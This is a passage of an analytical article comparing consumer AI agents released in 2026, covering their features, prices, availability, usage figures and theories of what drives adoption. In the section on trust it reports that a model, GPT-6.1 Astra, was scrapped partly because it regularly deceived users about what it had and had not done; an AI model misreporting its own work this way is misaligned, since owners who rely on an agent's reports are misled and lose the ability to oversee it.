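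The new version has a conversational browser interface that looks more like ChatGPT than a programmer's control panel. This partly removes the barrier for people who couldn't use OpenClaw because it required a command line. Someone still has to install and maintain the program, though, and most of the new features are for employers' technical staff. For example, when an employee requests administrator rights, another administrator must approve the request.

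Security also improved, with stronger sandboxing, better password handling and a record of who did what. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw can now address many of the concerns that led people to build alternatives such as NanoClaw, but "not necessarily by default". The defaults matter a great deal because hobbyists, unlike a company's security team, may never look at the settings.

Peter Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in February to build an agent his mother could use, was still leading OpenClaw's announcements in August. His team had spent two months using OpenClaw to build OpenClaw. This helps them find faults that programmers notice, but few of the problems that would confuse users like his mother.

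### The products compared

The table shows each agent's most recent known terms. The entries on when an agent asks come from the companies' descriptions and settings, not from tests of how the agents behave.

| Agent | Where it runs | What it reaches | When it asks | Price | Countries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Google's cloud; can also use the user's Chrome | Google apps, connected apps, websites | Should ask before high-stakes actions | From $19.99 a month in the US; free in six countries as Tasks in Gemini | More than 160; not the EEA, UK, Switzerland or Nigeria as of late October | Released to subscribers |
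| Gemini agent for work | Google's cloud | Google's work apps, Slack, Microsoft 365, company systems | Company controls permissions | Business product | Not specified | Announced October 8 |
| Muse | A virtual machine for each user | Everyday apps; its own browser | Before starting a job; Sentinel checks its actions | Free | US, Canada, EU | Released |
| Dots | A cloud computer for each dot | Connected apps | When an action falls outside the user's limits | Pro plans from $100 a month, or Business Premium | Pro users outside the EEA, UK and Switzerland | Gradual release; beta for large companies |
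| Claude Duet | Apparently Anthropic's servers | Connected apps | Before acting for the user; a classifier also approves actions | Included in Pro and Max, from $20 a month | US | Preview with a waitlist |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | The owner's computer, a server or a shared cloud session | Local files, connected apps, websites | According to the owner's settings | Free, plus model use | No fixed list | Released |

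The agents in the table have become very similar in design. All of them can keep working while the user is away and connect to other apps. They differ far more in price and access. People in Paris can now use Muse for free but can't buy Spark, which is also unavailable in Lagos. Americans can get Spark today for $20 a month but may have to wait for Duet.

### New leadership at Google DeepMind

Google changed the leadership of its AI lab just before this run of releases. Jungco (2026), in *Google Reshuffles AI Leadership as Jeff Dean Leaves*, reported on August 6 that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He wanted more time for long-term research. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reports to Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left with several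 senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, introduced Project Mariner with Hassabis in 2024 and was involved in the "strike team" on coding models in April. He has therefore worked directly on the abilities in which Google's leaders thought the company was behind, which may speed up its work on agents. However, losing several experienced engineers at once could slow development of the models those agents use.

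Neither effect is visible yet. Google added Spark to Gemini Live only three weeks after the change, too soon for new management to have had much influence on it. The October releases are a little more informative because Google kept to a quick schedule, but teams usually plan such products months ahead.

### How many people use agents

The largest usage figures are for chatbots. Alphabet reported on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A month earlier, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The gap is larger than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, and a weekly count leaves out most of them. Neither figure measures agent use. When Alphabet announced its figure, most Gemini users had to pay to use Spark, and dots were available only on OpenAI's most expensive plans.

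Google Cloud's numbers also don't measure how much companies use agents. It reported in October that nearly 500 customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, and that nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies used Gemini Enterprise. Those tokens could come from agents or from a program that sorts customer reviews, and a company counts as a user no matter how many of its employees have access.

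Meta's figure covers only its agent, Muse. Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is about one in thirty of the roughly 300 million adults in the two countries. Muse launched on September 8, not in August as Veiga writes, so it had gained an average of about 230,000 accounts a day over 43 days.

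Not every account belongs to a regular user, however. ChatGPT agent lost about three-quarters of its weekly users within months of its launch. If Muse also kept only a quarter of its accounts, it would have about 2.5 million regular users, far fewer than Codex had in July. Muse's retention may differ. It is free and came out a year later with a better model, so people may have stayed longer, or they may have signed up out of curiosity and given up sooner.

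The best recent evidence on OpenClaw is public interest, which Franzen describes as far below its March peak, linking to Google's data on US searches. Searches can fall while use holds steady, because people who already run OpenClaw have little reason to search for it. But a product still spreading quickly to new people would normally keep attracting searches.

### Reach and data

One theory is that distribution and data decide the competition. If so, the companies with the most users should soon have the most popular agents, even if they start late with an ordinary product. Muse fits this well. Meta entered after OpenClaw, Cowork and Spark, put its agent inside WhatsApp and had 10 million accounts in six weeks. OpenClaw had no existing audience and lost momentum after the initial excitement.

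Muse may also have grown because it is free. Google's reach hasn't had a fair test yet, because Google was still charging for Spark in most countries. If 1% of the Gemini app's monthly users ran tasks in Spark, they would equal all of Muse's accounts in October. The free version in six countries will be a better test if Google ever publishes its results.

The argument that Google's hold on people's email and calendars would be hard to copy weakened over the year, as companies kept opening such data to one another's agents. In July, Anthropic let Claude send email and change calendars in Microsoft 365 for companies whose administrators allow it. In October, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar on every plan, including the free one. Google's own work agent connects to Slack and Microsoft 365.

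Some data is still exclusive to one company's agent. In its European launch, Meta suggested using Muse to find fashion from short videos the user has saved on Instagram, which a rival's agent may not be able to see. That helps when buying a jacket, but most errands require only a confirmation email or a free afternoon in the calendar, which any of these products can find.

### The best model

According to a second account, the model matters most. Users should move to whichever agent has the most capable model, and a company with a weaker one should struggle however many people it can reach. Microsoft's decision in the spring to build Copilot Cowork on Claude, despite its long partnership with OpenAI, gives this account some support, as does Google's decision to offer Claude in its work agent.

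But both cases also show how a company can avoid the problem, since Microsoft and Google can rent a better model and keep the customer. OpenClaw's owners have always been able to switch to the best model on the day it comes out, yet interest fell while models improved. Muse, the agent with the most sign-ups on record, is even harder to explain by its model's ability. It launched on Muse Spark, but Zuckerberg described a different model, Muse Wonder, as Meta's "first frontier model", implying that Muse Spark wasn't one.

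Ability probably matters most up to a threshold. ChatGPT agent's problems with speed and reliability probably helped drive its users away. People might regularly use an agent that fails one errand in twenty, but one that fails half the time is a nuisance even if it's free. Above the threshold, people may care more about whether an agent works in the messaging app they already use.

### Trust

The third view is that an agent's success depends on whether people will let it into their accounts. Newton argues that giving an agent access to messages, email and bank details requires enormous trust in the company. If this view is right, a company with a poor reputation will have trouble finding users, and companies will give up some speed or capability in order to look safe.

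Meta's sign-ups seem to count against the first prediction. In August, the company agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 American states about the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Millions of people opened Muse accounts over the next two months, so distrust of Meta evidently didn't keep them from trying its agent. They may have trusted it with very little, though, because a person can ask Muse for an exercise plan without connecting an email account.

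The second prediction did better. The day before it introduced dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. That is close to the worst fault an agent can have if it works while its owner sleeps, since the owner relies on its report. OpenAI ran dots on the older GPT-6 Astra instead and assured users that it was much better behaved. Here OpenAI put users' trust ahead of having the newest model. Anthropic also gave up users, at least for a time, by putting Duet behind a waitlist, though a shortage of computing power could explain that equally well.

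The most useful measure of trust would be the share of users who let an agent send email or spend money without asking each time. These users have presumably checked the agent's work for a while and found it good enough, or have stopped checking. None of these companies is known to have published this figure.
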